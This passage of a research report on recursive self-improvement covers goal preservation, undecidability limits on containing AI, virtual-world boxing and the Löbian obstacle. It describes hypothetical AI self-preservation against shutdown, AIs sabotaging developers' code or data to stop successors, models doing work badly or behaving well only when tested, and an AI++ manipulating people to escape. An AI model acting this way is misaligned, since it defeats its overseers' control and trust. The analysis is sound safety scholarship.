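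In their main example, a paperclip machine of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was safe, and they would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes the code easy to check. It expects to make more paperclips that way than if they turned it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, it no longer wants to harm them.

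A system might also build a successor with different goals from its own because those goals would make the successor a better negotiator. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing from each other. An agent could also make itself a poor target for blackmail by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to paying.

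These cases do not contradict the theorem about realistic agents. The examples from Miller and colleagues depend on onlookers who read the agent's code and treat it differently as a result. Everitt and colleagues rule out such onlookers by assuming that what an agent perceives next depends on its ordinary actions but not on its modifications to itself. In both papers, the agent judges the change by its present goals.

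Miller and colleagues think that how much of its original goal a system keeps depends on the competition. A system far stronger than everything around it has no need to please anyone and will keep its goal. One with a few powerful neighbours will change its goal somewhat. In a very competitive world, where falling slightly behind means destruction and the competitors cannot agree to hold back, each system gains a little by giving up a bit more of its goal to become a better ally or a less attractive target. The survivors would end up caring about almost nothing except being good allies and unattractive targets. This scenario is extreme, and the paper leaves open whether the systems could agree on a limit.

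A series of such changes can also leave a system with goals it would originally have opposed. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance by each adopting both goals equally. They then meet a stronger machine that values thumbtacks, opposes paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maker now aims for a world without paperclips, though each change it agreed to was an improvement by the goals it had at the time. It could have protected itself by adding a strong aversion to any later change that its original goal would count as a loss, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust its new goals.

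The same thing can happen over generations if each system compares its successor's goals only with its own. The argument for goal preservation applies before a change. Afterwards, the new system protects its new goals and has no reason to restore the old ones. It is also debatable whether a system that drops a goal has made a mistake. An agent is irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but this no longer applies once it has dropped the goal. Realistic agents avoid this problem because, by definition, they judge the whole future by their present function.

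### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most goal-seeking AI systems that could improve themselves would have good reason not to, at least until they had solved alignment. He starts from three standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI: its goals could be anything, almost any goal gives it a use for power and resources, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. He argues that all three also hold when the builder is an AI system.

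Being able to copy its own goal into a successor may not make alignment much easier for an AI system than it is for people. Salib goes through the ways a system might try. Suppose that a machine's objective function, the formula that scored it in training, gives it credit for every paperclip it makes. If the machine gives a more capable successor its own copy of that function, the successor gets credit only for the paperclips the successor makes, so the two compete for the same steel and the successor is the stronger competitor.

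The machine could instead reward its successor by the same score, so that both gain from every paperclip. This also fails if the machine learned to value something other than what the score measures, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In Salib's example, a machine earned its rewards by bending metal and so came to value bending. Its successor, trained on the same score, discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher, but the first machine would see it as a failure because it uses up metal without bending it.

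Salib cites an experiment that shows this kind of slip. Researchers trained an agent by rewarding it only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they put the agent in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

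He gives several reasons to expect such slips by default. In training, many goals are correlated with the intended one, so the first rewards will probably reinforce one of those instead. A concrete goal is also easier to plan with. People can plan a morning around food, but hardly around their number of descendants. Developers also discard systems that cheat to raise their score, which removes some of the systems that care about the score itself. To pass on its actual values, the machine would have to find them among billions of parameters, which people have not learned to do either.

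Whether a system holds back then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning an improved system. If it can align its successors by the time it can build them, it need not pause. If it can improve itself before it can see the danger, it will keep doing so until it sees the danger. Salib thinks a system will most likely see the danger first, then learn to improve itself, and learn alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

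He adds that the more dangerous orders are likely only in worlds that would be safer for other reasons. For instance, if alignment were easier than improving AI, people should solve it soon, because they can already improve AI. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", which would give people a fair chance to solve alignment first.

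Competition might push AI systems to build successors even if each would rather not. Salib thinks AI systems could escape this race more easily than people could, because there would be few of them at first, copies could predict one another, and some systems might be able to show each other their code. He suggests they might also stop people from building better AI, by corrupting data or planting bugs in developers' code, and describes this as a way AI might save people from themselves. But developers would then have lost control of their systems well before anyone built superintelligence, and only the systems would decide which research was too dangerous.

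### Would the reluctance last?

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposite view. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from AI. It expects AI systems that can improve themselves to do so, because more intelligence helps with almost any goal, and to correct whatever they consider flaws. A system that began with something like human curiosity might replace it with a colder calculation of what information is worth. The system would consider this change in its values an improvement, but people might regret it.

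The disagreement with Salib is partly about the probabilities and payoffs involved. The sorting machine has an expected score of 8 over ten days if it changes nothing. Suppose that a better successor would score 10 if it shared the machine's goal and 1 if it did not. If p is the chance that it shares the goal, building it is worthwhile when 10p + (1 − p) > 8, so p must be above 7/9, or about 78%. If the goal were a total with no upper limit, and a better successor that shared it could score 80, a chance of about 9% would be enough. If the machine's owners were about to replace it with a system that would score 1, any chance above zero would be enough.

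Salib's argument is therefore strongest for a system that is secure and has little to gain. He points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human developers. But it gives those systems just as much reason to build successors of their own quickly, even risky ones.

A system might also be able to upgrade itself with almost no risk to its goals, by running faster or making more copies of itself without new training. Salib answers that if a machine wants to maximise the metal it bends itself, a copy of it is a competitor. He thinks such self-centred goals are likely because training rewards a system for what it does itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members want. On speed, he says that better hardware might require something like building a chip factory, which people might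 notice, and that a mind running much faster would face different choices. He concedes that this is a limited and relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement.

Salib's answers do not rule out this route. A system can run faster with better software or more existing chips. It could also delete its copies after each task, before they had much time to compete with it. Salib is right that these upgrades are less dramatic than a new design, but Chalmers noted that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. A system that became faster in safe ways would also have more time to study the riskier changes.

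The systems that people would trust most may also be the most reluctant to build successors. A system with a simple goal, such as more paperclips, no matter how they are made or who makes them, may find it fairly easy to check whether a successor has the same goal. A system that cares about many of the things people care about has more values that could be copied wrongly. If so, the well-meaning system would wait while the paperclip maker went ahead. The difference may be small for systems built by training, because a goal that is short to write down is not necessarily easy to instil or to find in the weights. Nobody has established how much a simpler goal helps.

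An AI system might also solve alignment for itself but not for people. Salib's argument that easy alignment would be good news assumes that the problem is about equally hard for both. But an AI system could run experiments on copies of itself and compare their behaviour with its own, which people cannot do with their own minds. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* essay suggests that AI systems may learn to understand and edit their own weights, or may design a kind of AI that is easier to understand. Such a system could build successors faithful to its own goals, including goals its makers never intended. It would then no longer be reluctant to build them, even though people would still not have solved alignment.

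The most practical objection is that developers will order the work whatever the system prefers. Salib grants that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. He also sets aside narrow tools that people use to improve AI but that have no notion of their own goals, since his argument concerns rational agents. Most of the work described earlier in the report lies between these cases, with people setting the direction and AI systems writing code, running experiments and building training environments. A model that dislikes such work would have to refuse it, do it badly or change the result. Developers would probably notice refusals and train them away, and they are more likely to keep using models that do the work well. Both practices favour systems that are willing or that hide their unwillingness.

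### What current models reveal about their preferences

Asking a model what it wants is the easiest test and probably the least useful. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site describes asking the free version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2025, how it would like to be different. ChatGPT replied that it would like to remember earlier conversations and better grasp ambiguity and emotion. The site does not treat this as evidence that the model wanted to change, because language models will also claim to be hungry or to have gone on holiday with an ex-wife. The site's guess is that models do not yet have such preferences. The question was also about improvement in general, not about a successor that might have other goals.

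Models' behavior is better evidence. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could readily explain the argument about AI risk, including the version in which one AI endangers another, but it did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Models have since become much better at research, so, as he expected, they could recognize the danger before they could do the work. The RSI Arena experiment and METR's study of Anthropic suggest that no general pause has followed.

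This weakens Salib's argument at one step but does not refute it. He treats the ability to see the danger as enough to make a capable agent hold back, yet current models can explain the danger while helping to build more capable models. They may lack lasting goals of their own that a successor could threaten, or they may have such goals but give them less weight than the instruction they were given. However, Salib's forecast begins when AI can do every cognitive task as well as an average human, and it assumes that the systems have some say in whether they build successors. The RSI Arena agents were also not building replacements for themselves.

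An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the successor's goals. Researchers would give a model the same training job in three versions: for a successor that keeps the model's goals, for a successor with different goals, and for an unrelated system that won't replace any model. If the model protects its goals, its work should get worse mainly in the second version. If it resists being replaced at all, its work should get worse in the first version too. Work of equal quality in all three would fit a model with no preference, but also one that recognised the test and changed its behaviour because of it.

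## Can a successor's behaviour be predicted without running it?

A successor is a computer program, so its makers have a complete description of it before it runs. They could try to predict its behaviour from that description and then decide whether to run it, but two mathematical results, from 1936 and 1953, show that no method of doing so works for every program. Several authors have used these results to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. The results are correct, but they imply less about any particular AI system than some of these authors suggest.

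### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can do this.

Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program that gives its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops at once if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

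In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends on a program's behaviour rather than on how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Such properties are undecidable, which means that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, whether a program ever prints the letter X is undecidable, although it is easy to check whether its code is under a hundred lines long. Rice's theorem applies to safety because safety concerns what a program does.

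### A program that does harm if another program stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these results to AI. To contain a program, in their sense, is to let it run if it will not harm people and to block it if it will. That requires a harm-checker, a procedure that determines whether a given program with a given input will harm anyone. They prove that no general harm-checker exists by describing a program called HaltHarm, which works as follows:

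1. It takes any program T and any input I.
2. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that T itself cannot hurt anyone.
3. If T stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops, because otherwise it never gets to step 3. A harm-checker that was right about every program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T and I can be anything, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

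For example, T could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to find out whether this version of HaltHarm is safe. The harmful action may be well understood, and the only difficulty is determining whether the program ever reaches it.

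Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to AI by assuming that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one way of harming people. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem. They add that people may not be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived, because superintelligence is also a property of a program's behaviour.

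Whether a program will ever do harm is an undecidable question, and running the program can settle it only if the answer is yes. If the program does harm after an hour, anyone who runs it for an hour in a safe place will find out. But no length of run can confirm that a program never does harm, because it might still do harm in the next minute.

### When there is no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram described another obstacle to prediction, which he called computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method can find its outcome in far fewer steps than running it takes.

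Cellular automata are the standard illustrations. The simplest kind is a row of black or white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Under one such rule, a cell is black if it or either of its neighbours was black at the previous step. Starting from a single black cell, the black region grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we can calculate without running the automaton that the region will contain 2,000,001 cells after a million steps.

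Now take the rule that Wolfram numbered 30. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, and leaving out the white cells on either side, the first steps are:

```
step 0          1
step 1         111
step 2        11001
step 3       1101111
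step 4      110010001
```

The middle cell's values begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue without any obvious pattern. The straightforward way to find its value at step one million is to work through every earlier step, which means filling in up to a trillion cells. Wolfram conjectured that no method is much quicker.

Irreducibility is a milder limit than undecidability. Running the automaton is guaranteed to reveal the middle cell's colour, and irreducibility means only that no other method is much faster. For an undecidable question, no method is certain to give an answer in every case, however long it runs. Irreducibility therefore matters less to a developer who can run a copy of the system somewhere safe.

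An irreducible process can also have features that are easy to predict. Under rule 30, black can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so after a million steps every cell more than a million places from the start must still be white. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible processes become predictable when small-scale detail is ignored. Developers might likewise be able to prove that a successor will stay within certain limits, even if they cannot say what it will do. Nobody knows how many useful limits of this kind a highly capable AI system would have.

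### Predicting something more intelligent than oneself

Other arguments start from intelligence rather than from programs in general. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
2. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions.
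3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as it is.
4. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Whether steps 2 and 3 are true depends on what the person is allowed to use. Someone who runs an identical copy of the system could announce each decision in advance, as with a chess program. If that doesn't count because the copy is doing the predicting, then the argument covers only unaided prediction, and developers have no reason to work unaided. In their survey of such arguments, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the proof as not rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman".

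The conclusion also applies only to predicting every decision precisely. It doesn't rule out predicting most decisions, or the ones that matter. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and he expects unpredictability to be worst for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains.

In the essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that even a method designed for one particular system would fail if that system were intelligent enough. By a safety predictor they mean a procedure that determines in advance whether a system's actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. Their argument can be laid out like this:

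1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated.
2. A safety predictor must be simpler than the system it is for.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any procedure that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
4. A safety predictor would give the results of any deliberation that could lead the system to act unacceptably.
5. So if such a system had a safety predictor, it could use the predictor to be certain of those results in advance.
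6. That contradicts the first premise, so there can be no safety predictor for such a system.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support the first premise by intuition rather than proof. To deliberate is to weigh reasons, and they think nobody can be sure of the result without doing the weighing. They grant that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the calculation would take far more work than the choice itself, so the person could not use it to decide sooner.

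They discuss three ways prediction might still be possible. A system might be unable to run its own predictor, but they know of no way to build a flexible learner with this limitation. The predictor might be more complex than the system without being intelligent itself, which they consider pure speculation. The predictor might also give probabilities instead of certainties. They concede that their argument does not cover this last case, because people often predict their own behaviour with high confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner.

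They still doubt that probabilities would be enough, partly because of Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem. They take it to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, so a controller for an advanced AI would be as complex and dangerous as the AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns only optimal control, and that a good enough controller need not be optimal. For instance, a fuse keeps an appliance from drawing too much current without modelling what the appliance does.

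The argument also has a gap between its first and fourth premises. A chess program cannot determine which move it will choose until it has searched, but it can determine beforehand that the move will be legal, because it considers only legal moves. A property of a decision can therefore be known before the decision itself, and predicting safety requires only the property. So the argument has some force for systems that might consider a harmful action and choose it if the reasons seemed good enough, but not for systems that are unable to choose one. It leaves open whether anyone can build a highly capable system that is unable to choose harmful actions.

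### How much this matters for a single system

The halting problem and Rice's theorem apply to procedures that must work for all programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use calculators to show how checking every possible program differs from building one that works. One can write a program that behaves like a calculator unless some other program stops, so no general procedure can tell which programs are calculators. Engineers can still build reliable calculators because they choose which program to write.

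Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones with confidence. They note that engineers can prove some programs correct, such as those that schedule trains. But they doubt that this helps with superintelligence, which would need the whole world as its input to work on problems like epidemics and poverty.

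It may still be possible to check the safety of a system that can run any program. A web browser can run almost any program that a web page contains, but its designers can still deny those programs access to the user's files. The difficulty arises when harm depends on how an arbitrary computation turns out, as it does by construction in HaltHarm. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that builders of highly intelligent systems have to show that their systems lack this dependence, and that nobody has a promising way of doing so. They are right that the builders should have to show it, but the lack of a safety proof doesn't establish that safety is impossible.

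*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims to derive the inevitability of misalignment from undecidability and irreducibility. This claim calls for similar caution, because the lack of a general test for which programs halt does not mean that no program halts.

#### Finite machines

The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory can be in only 2ⁿ different states. If it receives no outside input and runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever. Running it for long enough therefore shows whether it will ever stop.

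Fully checking a computer with 20 bits of memory takes about a million steps. With a million bits, which is tiny by modern standards, the number of states has over 300,000 digits. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a more practical limit. They add that fully checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. Finite memory thus makes the problem solvable in principle, but solving it usually takes far too much computation.

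A time limit helps more, because it is always decidable whether a program with a known input will do harm within its first million steps. Somebody can simulate those steps in isolation. In practice, though, the inputs come from the outside world, and nobody knows them in advance.

#### Building only what can be checked

In light of Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues argue that developers should start with a few components that provably have the property they want, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This would replace building an arbitrary AI system and then trying to establish that it is safe. Developers can build an unlimited number of systems with the property this way. The method leaves out many safe systems, but developers don't need to identify those.

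Ordinary neural networks are a partial example. They consist of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, each of which takes a fixed time, so the network always finishes. If the input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs. But a prompt of 100 characters at eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹, possible inputs, which is far too many to test.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter. A "judge" program examines each output, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a standard one it accepts, so no rejected output can get through, whatever the network does. As they acknowledge, the difficulty is then in writing the judge. This is especially hard when the output is the design of a successor, because judging the design by how the successor would behave requires predicting that behaviour, which is the original problem. The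 filter avoids this only if the judge accepts nothing but designs made from approved parts.

The guarantee is also weaker for an AI agent, which typically runs a language model repeatedly, using each output to decide what to do next. The loop might never end, and a judge that checks one output at a time might accept every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole. Melo and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the number of steps, or a mechanism that eventually forces the system into a final state. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward, though this only gives the system a reason to stop and doesn't force it to.

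Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This is true if the number of possible inputs is also limited. A program that always halts may still respond badly to one input among infinitely many, and no general procedure can rule that out. Melo and colleagues add that being certain to halt does not make a system aligned.

#### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

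Yampolskiy grants that people can predict a chess program's goal without predicting its moves, and cites IBM's Deep Blue. Physical law supports other broad predictions. He quotes the argument that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. A designer who cannot predict a successor's actions has to approve it on general grounds like these. If the designer is an AI that requires proof, the Löbian obstacle also limits how far it can trust a successor that reasons the same way.

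Predicting an outcome from a system's goal requires knowing the goal, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can know it without first predicting the system's behaviour. If "goal" is just a summary of what the system tends to do, using it to predict behaviour is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one, as did an agent that kept collecting keys it did not need. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that writing a known goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but the most promising systems are not built that way.

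Chess also makes prediction look easier than it is, because its rules allow only moves on the board. An agent in the open world can reach most goals in countless ways, and Yampolskiy expects the great majority of those ways to be unsafe. People who correctly predict that such an agent will cure a disease would still know little about what else it will do along the way unless they also knew its limits.

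### Systems that change

A successor may go on changing after somebody has checked it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can know in advance whether safety will survive such a change. He represents self-modification by a fixed rule that turns each program into a new one. Let P be the set of safe behaviours, f the behaviour of the present program and Φ(f) the behaviour of the modified one. The program's status survives the change if

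f ∈ P if and only if Φ(f) ∈ P,

that is, if the old and new programs are both safe or both unsafe. Under Gumbau Mezquita's conditions, some programs keep their status and others lose it. Since keeping it is a property of behaviour, by Rice's theorem no general procedure can tell which programs do. So far the reasoning is correct.

He then concludes that even if we know the present program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This does not follow, as his own example shows. A program counts as safe here if it gives an answer to every input. The change keeps the program's answer to input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input, so we know that every modified program is unsafe without examining the present one. The theorem holds in this example only because no general procedure can tell whether the *present* program is safe, but his conclusion assumes that we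 already know it is.

For other kinds of change the conclusion is right. Suppose a program counts as safe if it halts on input 0, and the new program treats input 0 exactly as the old one treated input 1. The new program is then safe only if the old one halts on input 1. Knowing that the old program halts on input 0 doesn't settle this, and a method that could settle it for every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Whether safety survives is therefore trivial to predict for some ways of making a successor, while for others no general method of prediction exists.

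The theorem also leaves out the most important kind of change, in which the result depends on a program's code and not only on its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita requires that two programs that behave the same still do so after the change, however different their code. But he describes recursive self-improvement as a system inspecting and rewriting its own code, and the result of that can depend on the code. Two language models with different weights could give identical answers today but behave differently after the same further training.

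His broadest claim is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Yet he accepts that the theorem may no longer apply if designers allow only a small set of changes, though this would limit the system's ability to improve. Guarantees conflict with unrestricted change, but a system can keep changing within limits and still have one. For example, a program might answer only from a list of approved replies, to which people add a new reply every day. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it never gives an unapproved reply.

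Gumbau Mezquita argues against Melo and colleagues that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems, even though each one can be checked in principle, and that a self-modifying system might turn into any of them. But developers who can halt the process between versions need to check only the next version, though even that may be impractical. He also points out a more practical problem: any check takes time, so a system that starts using its new version before the check is finished will act unchecked in the meantime. Developers can prevent this by making the system wait, if they accept the delay.

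### Running the successor in a virtual world

If people cannot predict a successor's behaviour from its design, they can run it where it can do little damage and watch. A harmful act in a simulation proves that the system is capable of it in those circumstances. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations that people tried. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any finite set of tests fixed in advance, there is a system that passes them all and fails everywhere else. He doesn't claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident, but a system that recognised when people were testing it could also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

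Irreducibility also means that, to see what a successor would do over a year, people might have to run a year's worth of its computation and supply it with a year's worth of events. Faster computers would shorten the time this computation takes, but the events would include people's reactions, which whoever runs the simulation could only guess.

Chalmers proposed in 2010 that people create early AI systems inside virtual worlds and study them there before giving them direct access to ours. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity". These systems could build successors, which could build their own, perhaps up to AI++, while people observed them and decided whether they were benign.

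Chalmers then argued that this ideal is unattainable. If nothing came out of the virtual world, people could not observe it, so it would be pointless. Once they observe it, what they see can influence them, and they have the power to let the systems out. An AI++ that knew enough about human psychology could exploit this. People would therefore have to keep information about themselves out of the virtual world as well. But they designed that world, and the systems could learn something about them from its design. Chalmers concluded that an AI++ that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

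He thinks the prospects are better with earlier and weaker systems. If people avoid communicating with these systems and build no exits into the virtual world, they can reasonably expect at least an initial period when they can watch the systems without giving them control over anything outside. He considers this almost certainly safer than starting with AI in robot bodies, though not foolproof. If the systems have undesirable properties, people can leave them isolated and slow the simulation while working on other systems. He is reluctant to recommend switching the simulation off, because the systems might be conscious.

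The host machine's computing power limits everything inside the virtual world, and simulating anything like a whole physical world would use a great deal of it. It takes less computing power to give the virtual world a simple physics and run the AI systems' minds as separate processes. The systems could then explore their surroundings without finding their own "brains", which makes it harder for them to improve themselves. Chalmers sees this as a possible advantage because people could examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

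However, denying systems access to their own workings also makes their successors harder to predict, because people can learn little about what the systems would build if they had that access. To find out, people would have to give them access to their own code and enough computing power to use it, which could produce the more capable systems that a virtual world is least able to contain. Chalmers suggests lowering the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication and granting access to the real world and to the systems' own code only later, if people decide that the systems are helpful and want them to become more capable.

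## Can a designer prove that a more capable successor will keep its goals?

Watching a successor in a virtual world covers only the situations that people try, while a proof could cover every situation. Some researchers have therefore hoped to build AI systems with a mathematical proof of good behaviour. The hard part is extending the proof to the successors those systems build, because each successor may be more capable than the system that has to approve it.

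### Provably friendly AI

Chalmers credits the idea of provably friendly AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The proof would have to show that the first system has certain benign values, and that any system with those values builds only systems that share them. Every later generation would then have them too. Without a proof, even a small chance that each system builds a successor with different values adds up to a sizeable risk over many generations. A proof would remove that risk as long as its assumptions were true.

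Chalmers saw such a proof as an ideal but thought AI would probably be built without one. Developments since 2010 support him, because companies train their language models without any proof of what the models value.

A proof would also need an exact definition of "benign values". If that definition were wrong, the proof could still show that the successor would keep its goals, but not that those goals were good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a result in which a system never modifies its goals, but its true score falls because its measured target differs from the real objective.

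### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, the statements from which its proofs begin. These describe its hardware, its own starting code, its rewards and costs, and whatever is known about its environment. The machine improves itself as follows:

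1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would change the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so the machine does not automatically make the first improvement it finds. Suppose one rewrite would raise its utility from 100 to 110 but delete the searcher, while another hour of searching would lead to a rewrite worth 130. The machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting, because waiting leads to higher utility. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites globally optimal, given the machine's axioms, resources and initial way of searching. The machine also evaluates each rewrite by its present utility function,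 so it has the same reason to keep its goal as the realistic agents described earlier.

The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any system of axioms and rules that can do ordinary arithmetic and never proves a contradiction leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, along with any whose proof would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber is not worried, because he thinks people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. But people often improve things by trial, and so did the Autoresearch agent, which cut the training time of Karpathy's chatbot without proving that its changes would work. A Gödel machine could use such trials only if its axioms let it turn the results into a proof about expected utility. If the axioms described the world wrongly, the machine could "prove" that a harmful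 rewrite was useful.

### Trusting decisions that nobody can foresee

A Gödel machine that replaces its searcher with a better one has to rely on a reasoner that will discover things it has not discovered itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their paper on the subject, states what they call the Vingean principle: a designer cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, as Yampolskiy also argued, so it has to reason about them abstractly, by asking what standards the successor will use to choose them.

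A chess player does something similar when deciding whether to think for another minute. It can know that its further thoughts will aim at winning without knowing what they will be. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* points out that the player would not bother to keep thinking if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

Standard decision theory is poorly suited to this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that the theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would gain nothing from a successor that was better at working things out, just as someone who knew every consequence of the rules of chess would have no use for a chess program. Fallenstein and Soares therefore focused on agents that reason by formal proof. Such an agent can know that its successor will act only on certain kinds of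 proof without knowing which proofs the successor will find.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that a designer and its successor both follow one rule: act only after proving, from the same axioms, that the action is safe. The successor is simply better at finding proofs. Before building it, the designer has to prove that this is safe, and the natural argument is short:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
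2. Whatever is provable is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The designer can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. It already relies on the axioms in step 2 for its own decisions, but it cannot prove step 2 from those axioms if they are consistent. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any system of axioms and rules that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself.

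To see why, let P be "pressing the red button is safe", and suppose the designer can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. A system that can handle arithmetic can also express sentences about themselves, so it can express this sentence, called L: "If L is provable, then P is true." The designer can now reason like this:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "L is provable" is provable too, because the system can check the proof of L.
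2. L and "L is provable" together imply P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
3. By the starting assumption, if P is provable, then P is true.
4. So if L is provable, P is true. That is exactly what L states, so the designer has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 4 gives P.

The designer has proved that pressing the red button is safe without using any facts about the button. It could use the same argument to prove that pressing the button is unsafe, or that 0 equals 1. A designer that accepts "whatever is provable is true" for its own system can therefore prove every statement, so its safety proofs are worthless.

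If the successor submits a proof that some action is safe, the designer can still check the proof and accept it. Löb's theorem only prevents the designer from approving in advance every proof the successor will ever find. Checking each proof would keep the designer in control, but the successor could then act only as fast as the designer could check.

#### Three generations

A designer can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Call ordinary arithmetic system A. System B is A with an extra axiom stating that whatever A proves is true, and system C is B with an extra axiom stating the same about B. Three generations could then use them in turn:

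| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that acts on proofs in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | Nothing as strong as A |

Each generation may be faster and better informed than the last, but it has fewer axioms to reason from. The third generation cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Starting with more axioms only delays the point at which this happens, since a chain of 25 handovers would need 25 extra axioms. A Gödel machine has the same problem if its justification for a rewrite depends on whatever the new version proves being true.

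### What the ways round it give up

In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what they called tiling agents, which can approve successors that share their design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Later researchers have found several partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle, each with a drawback.

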